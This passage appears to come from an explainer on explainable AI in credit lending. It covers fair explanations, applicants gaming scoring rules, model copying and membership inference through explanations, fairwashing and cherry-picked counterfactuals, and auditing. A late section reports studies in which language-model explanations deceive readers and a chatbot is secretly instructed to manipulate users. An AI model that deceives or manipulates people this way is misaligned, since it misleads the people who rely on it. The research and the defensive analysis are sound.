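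### The cost of acting on an explanation

Accurate explanations can still be more useful to one group than another. Under the loan formula, and given the bell curves assumed earlier, group 2 has more refused applicants than group 1, and they miss the passing score by more, 1.7 points on average compared with 1.3. If their debt stays the same, refused applicants in group 2 need a raise of about 8,400, while those in group 1 need about 6,600.

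The same raise may also be harder for some people to get. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of telling an applicant to earn another $15,000, which is correct advice but useless to someone whom employers keep out of better-paid jobs. The distance formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed for counterfactuals does not capture this, because it scales each change by how much people in the whole dataset typically differ. Staying at an address for another year counts as an equally small change for everyone, even if landlords rarely renew leases for people in group 2.

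### A definition of fair explanations

Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model can satisfy the usual fairness criteria and still reason unfairly. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. To rule this out, they define an explanation method E as fair if

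$$P\big(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x_{\text{rel}}, A = a\big) = P\big(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x_{\text{rel}}, A = b\big)$$

for every pair of groups a and b and every value of x_rel. Here X_rel stands for the features that are relevant to the task, which means everything except the protected attribute and its proxies. In words, among people who are alike in every relevant way, each group should get the same mix of explanations. They call this conditional invariance.

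The hardest part of using the definition is deciding which features are relevant, and the formula can't settle that. If years at address is relevant, the lender compares people with the same income, debt and years at address. They get the same attributions, so the explanations are fair. If years at address is a proxy for group membership, the lender has to leave it out of the comparison. People in group 2 then lose more points for their years at address than people in group 1 with the same income and debt, so the explanations are unfair. Like stability, the definition is only useful for explanations that are faithful.

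Popoola and Sheppard add five axioms for a fair explanation system. The table applies them to Shapley value explanations of the loan formula, with the average applicant as the reference.

| Axiom | Requirement | Loan formula |
|---|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people in different groups get similar explanations | Met |
| Counterfactual stability | Changing only the protected attribute leaves the explanation the same | Met if the years at address stay the same |
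| Distributional parity | Each group as a whole gets a similar mix of explanations | Not met: address averages +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 2 |
| Actionability symmetry | Acting on the explanation costs each group the same on average | Not met: raises of 6,600 and 8,400 |
| Epistemic accessibility | Every group is equally able to understand, contest and act on the explanation | Depends on the applicants as well as the formula |

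They say existing measures approximately cover the first four axioms, but none covers epistemic accessibility. The axioms can also conflict, as the fairness criteria do. For example, applying the same rule to every applicant satisfies process consistency but breaks distributional parity whenever the groups differ on a feature the rule uses.

### Whether post-hoc methods can certify fair reasoning

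Popoola and Sheppard's most far-reaching claim is that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", by which they mean fair reasoning. They base it on the proposition that, for any method that can only run a model and see its outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one for which the method produces the same distribution of explanations.

This proposition doesn't fit the paper's definition, which judges fairness only by the explanations people get. If two models produce the same explanation for every applicant, either both are fair or neither is. Two models could produce the same overall mix of explanations but distribute them differently among applicants. For example, among otherwise similar applicants, one model might cite debt for half of each group and address for the other half, while the other cites debt for everyone in group 1 and address for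 everyone in group 2. But an auditor could tell these models apart by sorting the explanations by group.

The claim makes more sense if "fair" describes how the model computes its scores. Two programs could give the same score to every possible applicant even if only one looks up the applicant's race. No test of outputs could distinguish them, but the difference would never affect anyone's score.

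Their proof sketch supports a different claim from the proposition, which covers every possible input. The sketch describes a form of fairwashing in which a model discriminates against real applicants but behaves like a fair model whenever an auditor tests it, so the explanations match on the auditor's test cases. It also assumes that the model treats the auditor's cases differently from real ones, which is plausible for the artificial files that LIME creates but much less so for a random sample of real applications that a regulator submits without warning. With enough of these applications, the regulator could estimate, within a margin of error, how differently the model treats the two groups, as long as the lender uses the same model for everyone.

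Popoola and Sheppard also apply their conclusion to all post-hoc methods, although some, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, use the model's internals. They inconsistently describe earlier work by Anders and colleagues, on which the sketch relies, as a proof of impossibility in one place and a set of specific attacks in another. Their statement that an audit gives "a lower bound on procedural fairness" seems backwards. An audit shows that there is at least as much discrimination as it finds, so finding none doesn't guarantee any minimum level of fairness.

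These objections do not refute the narrower claim that an auditor who sees only a model's answers to test cases can find discrimination but cannot rule it out. Popoola and Sheppard therefore prefer inherently interpretable models, which they say developers can design to satisfy the first four axioms. But the loan formula in this example is easy to read and still fails two of those axioms.

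## Gaming, copying and privacy: what explanations give away

Anyone who can read the loan formula to check it for unfairness can also look for ways to game it. Even a completely accurate explanation can do harm. Applicants may learn which entries on the form to change, and competitors may learn enough to rebuild the model. Outsiders may also learn something about the people whose records the lender used to build the model, or about the applicant who received the explanation.

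### Improving and gaming

The refused applicant scored 4 and needs 5. Suppose the refusal letter says they would have been approved if they owed a third less. They could repay 10,000 of the 30,000 they owe, which would make them better able to repay a new loan. Or they could move 10,000 into a relative's name and take it back once the new loan is paid out. The lender sees the same form and the same one-point rise either way. Moving the debt is gaming, which means changing one's inputs to get a better output without changing what the lender wants to measure.

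Real credit scores have this weakness. Lipton notes that borrowers can ask for higher credit limits or open new accounts simply to have more of them. The credit-scoring companies FICO and Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings and even suggest guides to improving them.

The lender has to know what causes repayment to tell gaming from improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives the example of job candidates who learn how an employer selects people. Some polish their résumés, while others contribute more to open-source software. Either may get them an interview, but only the open-source work is likely to make them better programmers.

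Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the problem as a game with two moves. Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school until parents start filling their attics with unread books. The designer moves first and publishes a rule f. Each person then decides whether to change their features from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′). If approval is worth v to them, and f is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, their best response is

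$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\,\big[v\,f(z) - c(x,z)\big]$$

So a refused applicant changes the form only if the cheapest change that brings approval costs less than v. An applicant who has only a refusal may struggle to find that change, but a counterfactual explanation comes close to providing it.

The designer should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after people respond, even if another rule fits the old records better. If h(x) is the right decision for the person as they were before any gaming, the aim is

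$$\max_f\; P\big(f(x') = h(x)\big)$$

Suppose the loan is worth 600 to each applicant, and it costs 300 to hide enough debt to gain a point. Applicants with debts to hide will pay for almost two points, so a cut-off of 5 now admits people whose real scores are barely above 3. The lender can raise the cut-off to 7. The refused applicant now needs three points, which would cost 900, and gives up. But someone whose real score is 6 has to spend 300 hiding debt to get a loan they already qualified for. Another applicant with an income of 20,000, no debts and two years at their address also scores 6, and the lender turns them away because they have no debt to hide.

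*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this kind of harm the social burden, defined as the average cost to qualified people of getting the right decision. It criticises earlier work for considering only the designer's accuracy. In the loan example, raising the cut-off restores some accuracy, but the burden falls largely on honest people near the borderline.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute nearly optimal rules for some kinds of cost, such as the price of extra books, but proved that the general problem is computationally intractable. A rule that resists gaming can still be simple enough to explain. In the settings that *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) analyses, the best rule always has just one or two cut-offs.

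According to *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), most of the theory assumes that designers and applicants know which features people can manipulate and at what cost. It also usually assumes that applicants respond rationally, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) challenges. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on real spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. But they simulated the spammers' responses, using costs they had estimated themselves.

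### How much gaming researchers have measured

For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. A contractor who built predictive policing software told him that people in the sector feared criminal gangs would send nine "guinea pigs" through an application process to look for loopholes, so that a tenth person could reliably get a passport. The contractor didn't describe a case in which this had happened. Veale notes that most of the interviewees' concerns about gaming were pre-emptive and that the evidence on gaming was poor.

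The interviews also show that gaming is hard to recognise. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018), the longer version of the study, describes a police project whose crime predictions became much less accurate within four weeks of a trial. It wasn't clear whether criminals had adapted to the new patrols or the patrols had dealt with the easiest cases.

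*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) summarises firmer evidence from studies of welfare programmes. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for a programme, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. People gamed a general rule or a question that hinted at one, so neither result shows how people respond to an explanation of their own case.

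Björkegren and colleagues also ran a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders often score people by how they use their phones. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded calls, texts and other activity. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered weekly rewards. One offer was up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as a high earner. The researchers showed some participants, chosen at random, the exact weights in the rule that determined the rewards, with a calculator for working out what each change in behaviour would earn them.

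They first paid people for single activities, to find out how easily each one could change. For each US cent offered per text, participants sent about 25 more texts a week. The same reward for calling different people during working hours added only half a person. The researchers then built two kinds of rule. The standard one used whatever best predicted the answer in the original data, while the robust one also took account of how cheaply people could change each activity. For income, the rules paid these amounts in US cents:

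| Activity | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each outgoing call | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each evening text | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which cost money to make, and cut the weight on sending texts by almost three quarters.

In the newest version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), revealing the standard rules made them perform 23% worse, averaged over several targets. With robust rules, the loss was 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points), so the true loss could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%.

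This is good evidence that people game a rule they can see and that a designer can reduce the damage in advance. It is much weaker evidence of how much gaming would harm a real lender. The income model explained only about 2% of the variation in participants' incomes before anyone had a reason to game it, and the comparison between disclosed rules rests on fewer than 500 weekly observations. Participants also saw every weight, far more than a refusal letter usually contains.

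### Making a rule harder to game

The robust rule works by reducing the reward for cheap changes. Björkegren and colleagues assume that a higher score always brings a larger reward, such as a bigger loan, and that each further change to a feature costs more than the last. If a feature has weight β, and k measures how costly it is for someone to change, then that person moves it from its natural value x₀ to

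$$x^* = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{k}$$

Their score therefore rises by β²/k. The weight on debt is −3, so someone with a k of 9 hides debt equal to a third of a year's income and gains one point. If every applicant did the same, the lender could raise the cut-off by a point and lose no accuracy. Accuracy suffers because some people can game the score more easily than others. In the Kenya experiment, gaming was 2.5 times easier for people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for those at the 10th. An applicant who finds it 2.5 times harder gains only 0.4 points, which leaves a gap of 0.6 points that has nothing to do with repayment. If the lender halves the weight on debt, that gap shrinks to a quarter of its size, or 0.15 points. But real differences in debt, which do matter for repayment, then also count half as much.

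A lender can often make a feature harder to fake without reducing its weight. If the lender used each applicant's average debt over the past year, taken from a credit register, then hiding a third of the debt for one month would add less than a tenth of a point. To gain a full point, the refused applicant would have to hide all their debt for four months. But someone who really repays a third of their debt would also have to wait a year for the full benefit.

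Few lenders could run an experiment like the one in Kenya to find out what people can fake, but asking people who know the applicants may be a reasonable substitute. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers, local staff and online workers, to predict the results. The respondents thought manipulation would be easier than it was, but their estimates of the costs had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones.

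Another defence is to explain only the causes that people can improve. The lender could advise the refused applicant to repay debt without mentioning how long they have lived at their address, since waiting another year there wouldn't make them any richer. That removes an incentive to lie about the address. But this applicant lost the most points for that, so the letter would omit the main reason for the refusal, and they couldn't correct a mistake in the date they moved in. The lender would do better to drop a feature it can't safely mention, or to check it against a tenancy record. Even advice about debt helps people who plan to hide it as much as those who plan to repay it, so the lender still needs a measure of debt that is hard to fake.

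### Why explanations make a model easier to copy

Companies may want to keep a model secret because it cost a lot to build. A copy would also help people who want to game the original, since they could try out changes in private as often as they liked. Even without explanations, people can copy a model by sending it many inputs and training another model on its answers, but each answer contains little information. For example, a refusal shows only that one applicant fell below the cut-off.

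An explanation can reveal far more at once. For the original loan formula, a single LIME explanation consists of the weights 2, −3 and 1, which is the whole formula. Many saliency maps are based on gradients, and Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) show in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that one gradient is enough to recover any weighted sum. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the number of gradients needed to recover a neural network with one hidden layer of h units grows roughly as h log h, however many input features there are. With outputs alone, the number of outputs needed grows at least in proportion to h times the number of features.

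Counterfactuals give away a model in a different way, because each one marks a point on the border between refusal and approval. The refused applicant could have got the loan with any one of three changes: an income of 35,000, a third less debt or one more year at the address. Those three points determine the lender's entire approval rule if the reader knows that it is a weighted sum. Wachter and colleagues recommend sending several counterfactuals to help the applicant, but a single letter containing them could disclose the whole rule.

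Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them about copying models. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, a copy of a model that read handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, while reaching it with labels alone took 1,000 queries. For larger image models, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Other researchers used counterfactuals to copy a model of income data, and after 1,000 queries the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. With suitable counterfactuals, attackers could recover decision trees and random forests exactly.

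Some models remain hard to copy even with explanations. One method used gradients to cut the queries needed to copy an image classifier from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still a very large number. Another study used LIME and SHAP to closely copy a simple model of breast cancer data with only 100 queries, but found that explanations of individual pixels did not help copy an image model.

Many studies also changed the attack along with the information available to it, so the explanation may not deserve all the credit. Oksuz and colleagues argue that researchers should measure

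$$\Delta = M(\text{outputs and explanations}) - M(\text{outputs only})$$

where M is the attack's success and everything else stays the same, including the number of queries and the attacker's other knowledge. One study that came close to this standard found that explanations improved the accuracy of the copies by up to 1.5 percentage points on two easy image tasks and by 7 to 9 points on two harder ones. Little research of this kind covers language models, so these results don't show how much their written reasons give away.

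### Limiting what a copier can learn

Query limits make copying slower, but they are a weak defence for simple models. One letter to an applicant is enough to reveal the loan formula, so limiting how many letters each applicant receives would not protect it. Someone copying a more complex model can spread the queries over many accounts, and the fewer queries an attack needs, the more it looks like ordinary use.

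The lender could instead give less detailed explanations. A letter might list time at the address, debt and income in order of importance, without any numbers. That would hide the weights, but the applicant wouldn't know whether to repay 1,000 or 10,000.

Adding noise to explanations can fail to prevent copying. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, distorting the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Counterfactuals generated under differential privacy, a formal way of adding randomness, worked better. Copies made with them were not much better than copies made without counterfactuals, and the explanations kept some of their usefulness. Even withholding explanations entirely would not fully protect a model, because attackers can sometimes estimate them from its outputs.

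### What explanations reveal about people's records

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns that the neighbour was diagnosed with the disease.

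Such attacks are possible because a model often fits its training cases more closely than new ones. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this overfitting as a main cause. Explanations can reveal this difference. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), the first extensive study of the problem, examined feature attributions. Oksuz and colleagues summarise its results: how much the numbers in a gradient explanation vary can help separate training cases from others, and other attribution methods leaked less. The distance from a person to their nearest counterfactual can also help show whether they were in the training data.

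The measured privacy risk varies greatly. An attack on a model of home equity credit used counterfactual distances to identify 5.13% of the people in the training data, while wrongly flagging 1% of those who were not. Guessing with the same false-positive rate would have identified 1%. If half the people an attacker checks were in the data, about 84% of those flagged would be correctly identified, but this would fall to about 5% if only one in a hundred were in the data. Similar attacks on some models of income and diabetes data did little better than chance.

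Some attacks on image models do much better. In one study, attacks that used seven explanation methods scored AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931, where 0.5 means guessing. Explanations don't account for all of the improvement, since a version of the attack without them also improved substantially on older methods.

Readable models can be less safe than black boxes. In a study by Naretto and colleagues, membership attacks succeeded more often against decision trees, and against simple models built to imitate a black box, than against the black boxes. A lender that publishes a readable model also can't withdraw it later or limit how many times people query it.

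An explanation can also reveal private information about the person who receives it. The refused applicant's Shapley values were −1 for income, −1.5 for debt and −2 for years at address. Anyone who knows the formula and the average applicant can work backwards to an income of 30,000, a debt of 30,000 and one year at the address. A letter with exact attributions can be as sensitive as the application form. Researchers have approximately reconstructed inputs from the explanations that commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM provide. In another study, explanations revealed people's race or sex better than the model's predictions did. Some of this leakage remained when the model hadn't used race or sex, because it had used proxies for them.

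### Differential privacy and its limits

The strongest protection for training records is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. A training procedure M has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D')\in S\big)$$

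Developers achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. The guarantee also limits membership attacks: the share of training members an attacker correctly identifies can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members they wrongly identify as members. With ε at 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no attack could identify more than about 2.7% of members, so the attack on the home equity model could not have reached 5.13%. The same limit applies to any explanation that a developer computes from the finished model without using the training data again.

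The noise makes the model less accurate, and the practical versions that Oksuz and colleagues review could substantially damage both predictions and explanations. The noise may also shift the cut-off, making advice to applicants harder to act on. The guarantee covers only training records, so it doesn't stop someone from copying the model or working out the refused applicant's income from their letter. The lender needs to protect the letter with ordinary precautions, such as encryption, limits on who can open it and a date for deleting it.

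Changing only the explanations can have smaller drawbacks. In *DeepLeak* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues studied 15 explanation methods for image models. They report that measures such as capping large values, hiding some values and adding noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. However, they warn that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who does not adapt. An attacker could adapt, for example, by requesting the same explanation 100 times and averaging the results, which can reduce the noise to about a tenth if the lender adds fresh noise each time.

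### Whether secrecy is the better answer

The simplest defence is to explain nothing, which does seem to limit gaming. When Björkegren and colleagues asked participants to behave like high earners without showing them the rule, their responses were erratic and often went in the wrong direction. Secrecy also makes sense where honest people have nothing to gain from advice, as with taxpayers being screened for fraud. One tax agency told Veale that it would publish which kinds of business it was examining for fraud, but feared that its model would become less useful if the weights were public.

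Refused loan applicants need advice from the lender, because without it they may spend a year saving for a larger deposit when they should have repaid debt. Secrecy protects bad formulas as well as good ones. If the penalty for a recent move is a mistake, keeping it secret mainly prevents applicants from pointing that out.

Giving the full rule to a regulator would solve some of these problems. The regulator could find the mistake without telling every applicant how to exploit the formula, though applicants would still get no advice. Secrecy can also extend to a system's own users. Another tax official told Veale that he didn't give his auditors the reasons for individual risk scores, in case they let those reasons guide their investigations. Those auditors would have found it harder to notice when a score was based on something irrelevant.

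Secrecy doesn't last either. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. People who apply often or can pay for expert help are the most likely to work out a secret rule, so honest first-time applicants may be the only ones who don't know it. Lenders often respond by retraining the model as behaviour changes, but they must wait for losses to reveal the gaming, and Björkegren and colleagues point out that the process may never settle down.

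The evidence supports withholding particular details more than withholding reasons altogether. Prison services in the UK and the Netherlands publish the weights of models that predict reoffending, according to Veale. Such models may be easier to publish because a prisoner can't change a past conviction, whereas an applicant can easily misstate how long they have lived somewhere.

A lender that says disclosure would ruin its model can estimate the damage without disclosing anything. It needs to measure how easily people can change each feature, and it can include features the model doesn't use to avoid revealing which ones matter. In the 2020 version of the Kenya study, Björkegren and colleagues used this method to predict that moving from a secret standard rule to a public robust one would raise the error by at most 4% on average. When they revealed the rules, the error rose by about 8%.

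## Misleading explanations and how to detect them

A lender that worries about what its letters reveal may also be tempted to make them misleading. If the penalty for recent movers falls mainly on one ethnic group, a letter that cites income will attract fewer complaints than one that cites the applicant's address. Presenting explanations that make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute, and Popoola and Sheppard regard this as a risk inherent in all such explanations. But a lender may not have to falsify anything, because a refusal usually has several true explanations to choose from.

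### Choosing among true explanations

Under the original formula, the refused applicant could have got the loan with an income of 35,000, a third less debt or one more year at their current address. If the lender's letters mention only income, each letter is true, but applicants never learn from them that the model also penalises people who have just moved.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose lender says she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. She never learns that the lender would also have approved her the first time if she had been a man. The lender had said that it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, but it gave her the one with two changes instead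 of the one with only one.

Their definition of cherry-picking starts from all the explanations the lender could have sent. If F is the set of models it considered and 𝒜 the set of methods it used to generate counterfactuals, the candidates for applicant x are

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) \mid f \in F,\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

The lender ranks these by some criterion, such as closeness to the applicant's real file, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

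$$\mathrm{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

A lender has cherry-picked an explanation if its own criterion would have put a different one first. The motive doesn't matter, so a clerk who sends the second-best explanation by mistake has also cherry-picked. The definition assumes that the criterion is sound, so it doesn't cover a lender that adopts a slanted criterion and sticks to it.

That assumption carries a lot of weight. This table measures the applicant's three possible changes in three ways, using the typical deviations assumed earlier.

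| Change | Plain distance | Distance divided by typical deviation | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% |
| A third less debt | 0.33 | 1.67 | 33% |
| One more year at the address | 1 | 0.4 | 100% |

All three measures are defensible, and each ranks a different change first. If the lender uses the middle column but sends the letter about income, it has cherry-picked. But it could also look at the results and then claim to rank by percentage change. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. The lender withholds part of its real procedure so that its choice appears to follow the stated one. A lender that claims to prefer the fewest changes has even more freedom, because each of the three changes involves only one feature, so they tie.

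### What an auditor can detect

What an outsider can detect depends on what the lender discloses. An auditor with full access has the stated model, method and criterion, including the random seeds, and can rerun everything. Hinns and colleagues tried this on census data with DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. In their scenario, the provider secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to send the nearest counterfactual, the auditor could see from ten cases that it often hadn't.

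The auditor did worse when the provider claimed to send the counterfactual with the fewest changes. The first ten explanations all fitted that claim, but eight of the first 100 had more changes than necessary. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding nothing wrong, and would need to check 36 to reduce that chance to 5%. Even a perfect match shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanations. The provider may have tried other procedures and discarded the results.

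An auditor with partial access, who lacks the random seeds or the model itself, for example, might check whether the explanations are worse than an honest provider's would be, since avoiding certain features should make good explanations harder to find. Hinns and colleagues tested this by running DiCE 200 times on the same 500 people with different seeds. Half of the runs could change any feature, and half could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes on average. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so excluding some features can prevent some pointless changes. Switching to a different version of DiCE made more difference than changing the seed. Explanation methods can also disagree without any manipulation, so an auditor can't treat an unusual explanation as proof of it.

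These results make cherry-picking hard to prove, but an auditor who can run the model may not need to prove it. They can test whether the model uses sex by changing the sex on a file and checking whether the decision changes. This test would miss a proxy for sex, but it doesn't depend on which explanations the lender chose to send.

Applicants who pool their letters have only the explanations. If hundreds of letters never mention time at the address, the applicants have a reason to ask why, but the lender might answer that it leaves out things people can't quickly change. Hinns and colleagues consider detection practically impossible at this level, except when the letters contradict a lender's claim that it uses a simple kind of model. In a weighted sum, for example, an extra year at the address always moves the score in the same direction. If one letter says that an extra year would have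 brought approval and a second says that one year less would have, they can't both describe the same weighted sum.

### Telling a correct explanation from a manipulated one

An auditor may also have to judge an explanation that someone has deliberately made false. Hinns and colleagues describe one proposed warning sign, an explanation model that matches the black box much less closely for some groups than for others. But this sign would produce false alarms, because LIME's accuracy for the worst-served group can fall more than 20 points below average even when nobody is trying to mislead.

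Rawal and colleagues tested whether measures of explanation quality can do better. They argue that a good measure should take account of the particular case and the particular model, and should ignore how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Their measure, AXE, guesses the model's decision on each case from its decisions on the most similar real cases, comparing only the features that the explanation names. If m(x_i) is the model's decision on case i and ŷ_i is the guess, the score over N cases is

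$$\text{AXE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = m(x_i)\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong.

The researchers ran the test on ten models that decided by a protected attribute alone. The credit models favoured men, and the criminal justice models favoured white people. Each model made nearly the same decisions as an openly discriminatory one, but its makers had altered it so that LIME or SHAP would attribute those decisions to a harmless decoy feature. The researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves, one citing the protected attribute and the others citing a decoy. A measure passed if it scored the correct explanation higher than every decoy explanation.

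AXE was compared with two measures, PGI and PGU, which change a person's features and track how the model's output responds. PGI changes the features that the explanation identifies as important, which should have a large effect if the explanation is correct. PGU changes the features identified as unimportant, which should have a small effect.

| Measure | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 | 0 |
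| PGI | 7 | 3 |
| PGU | 3 | 7 |

AXE's margins were wide. It gave the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1, and the decoys between 0.68 and 0.765.

This is a strong result, but the test suited AXE because each model depended on one feature, which was enough to predict almost every decision. A proxy would be harder, since AXE can also give a high score to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model refuses everyone who has moved in the past two years, and these people make up 90% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size. Group membership then predicts 90% of the model's decisions, and an auditor who compared it only with income and debt could easily conclude that the model uses it directly. The auditor also needs to know each person's group, which lenders may not record. The experiment also didn't include models designed to fool AXE, which a dishonest lender might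 build if regulators adopted it.

### Deceptive explanations and belief

People reading an explanation usually can't run such a test. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of the labels were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 300 participants to see a GPT-3 explanation with each label, while the other 289 saw only the label.

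Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and deceptive explanations added another 0.32. For true headlines, wrong labels lowered belief, and deceptive explanations lowered it further. Because explanations were assigned at random, this is good evidence that they caused some of the shift toward false beliefs.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is weaker, partly because the researchers had not planned it in advance. Also, someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three, so a deceptive explanation has more room to change the rating. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also included trivia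 statements, but its example counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation it calls deceptive was correct, and the headline results are safer to use.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had 205 people rate their trust in an AI's answers to exam questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, all with explanations written by a language model. In about 65% of cases, people said they based their rating on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones (an average of 4.53 versus 4.59). The experiment doesn't show how much trust the explanations created, since nobody saw a wrong answer without one. The researchers had also removed the least convincing explanations beforehand.

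When people relied on their own knowledge instead, trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. They trusted right answers more, but trust in wrong answers was almost the same as before, even though Fan and colleagues present this result as protection against misleading explanations.

Other evidence on who resists deception is mixed. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were not detectably better at resisting deception, and people who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, showed 602 people deceptive arguments about social issues. Those with little knowledge of the topic, little interest in it or low scores for reflective thinking were more vulnerable, though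 reflective thinking mattered for only two of the eight kinds of argument. The results may differ because one experiment asked about facts and the other about opinions, and because people who feel knowledgeable may not be. In separate interviews, ten people often accepted an argument's overall story even when they doubted its details.

A person with something to gain could also mislead people. In the 2025 study *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human argued for right or wrong answers in a ten-question quiz, and the humans earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Yeo and colleagues cite work by Schoenegger and colleagues as showing that language models persuade better than humans with such incentives.

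Logically invalid explanations, which would not support the label even if they were true, were easier to resist. With them, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than with logically valid explanations, about as much as deceptive explanations had added on average. But invalid logic did not significantly help people with true headlines, and a deceiver can write a valid argument from false premises.

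Warnings during a conversation had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer them towards a harmful view. After its third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they could also see which replies were manipulative and what hidden aim each might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of the other 250.

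The warnings were well informed because they came from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would not share. Smith and colleagues also had a language model try to detect manipulation from the text alone. Its agreement with human judges was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two human judges reached only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would also make people reject honest advice.

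### Defences and what each assumes

Since most readers can't spot a misleading explanation, the better defences limit what the lender can do or let someone else check it.

The lender could register its model, explanation method, distance measure, tie-breaking rule and random seeds before it refuses anyone. It could then no longer pick the most convenient reason for each applicant. This assumes that someone reruns the procedure and compares the results with the letters, and that the registered method is fair. A lender that expects trouble over addresses could register percentage change as its distance measure, knowing that this makes one more year at an address look like a huge change for anyone who has just moved. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to set a standard for each sector. Alternatively, the lender could be required to send all the single-feature changes that would have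 brought approval. It could then not select among them, but the refused applicant's three changes are enough to reveal the whole approval rule.

**Giving auditors access to the model and data.** An auditor with access can rerun letters, test protected attributes directly and use measures such as AXE. These checks depend on the lender handing over the model it really uses. The auditor can test this by collecting past decisions from applicants and running the same files through the supplied model. If that model and the one the lender uses disagree on 5% of files, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. Finding no discrimination in the test cases doesn't rule it out in other cases, which limits what auditors can certify.

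**Checking explanations against outcomes by group.** In the earlier example, the lender refused 7% of one group and 20% of the other. The reasons it chooses to give in its letters can't change those figures. If the letters all suggest that refusals depend on income, but the two groups have similar incomes, the auditor knows that the letters leave something out. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the lender's rule is justified.

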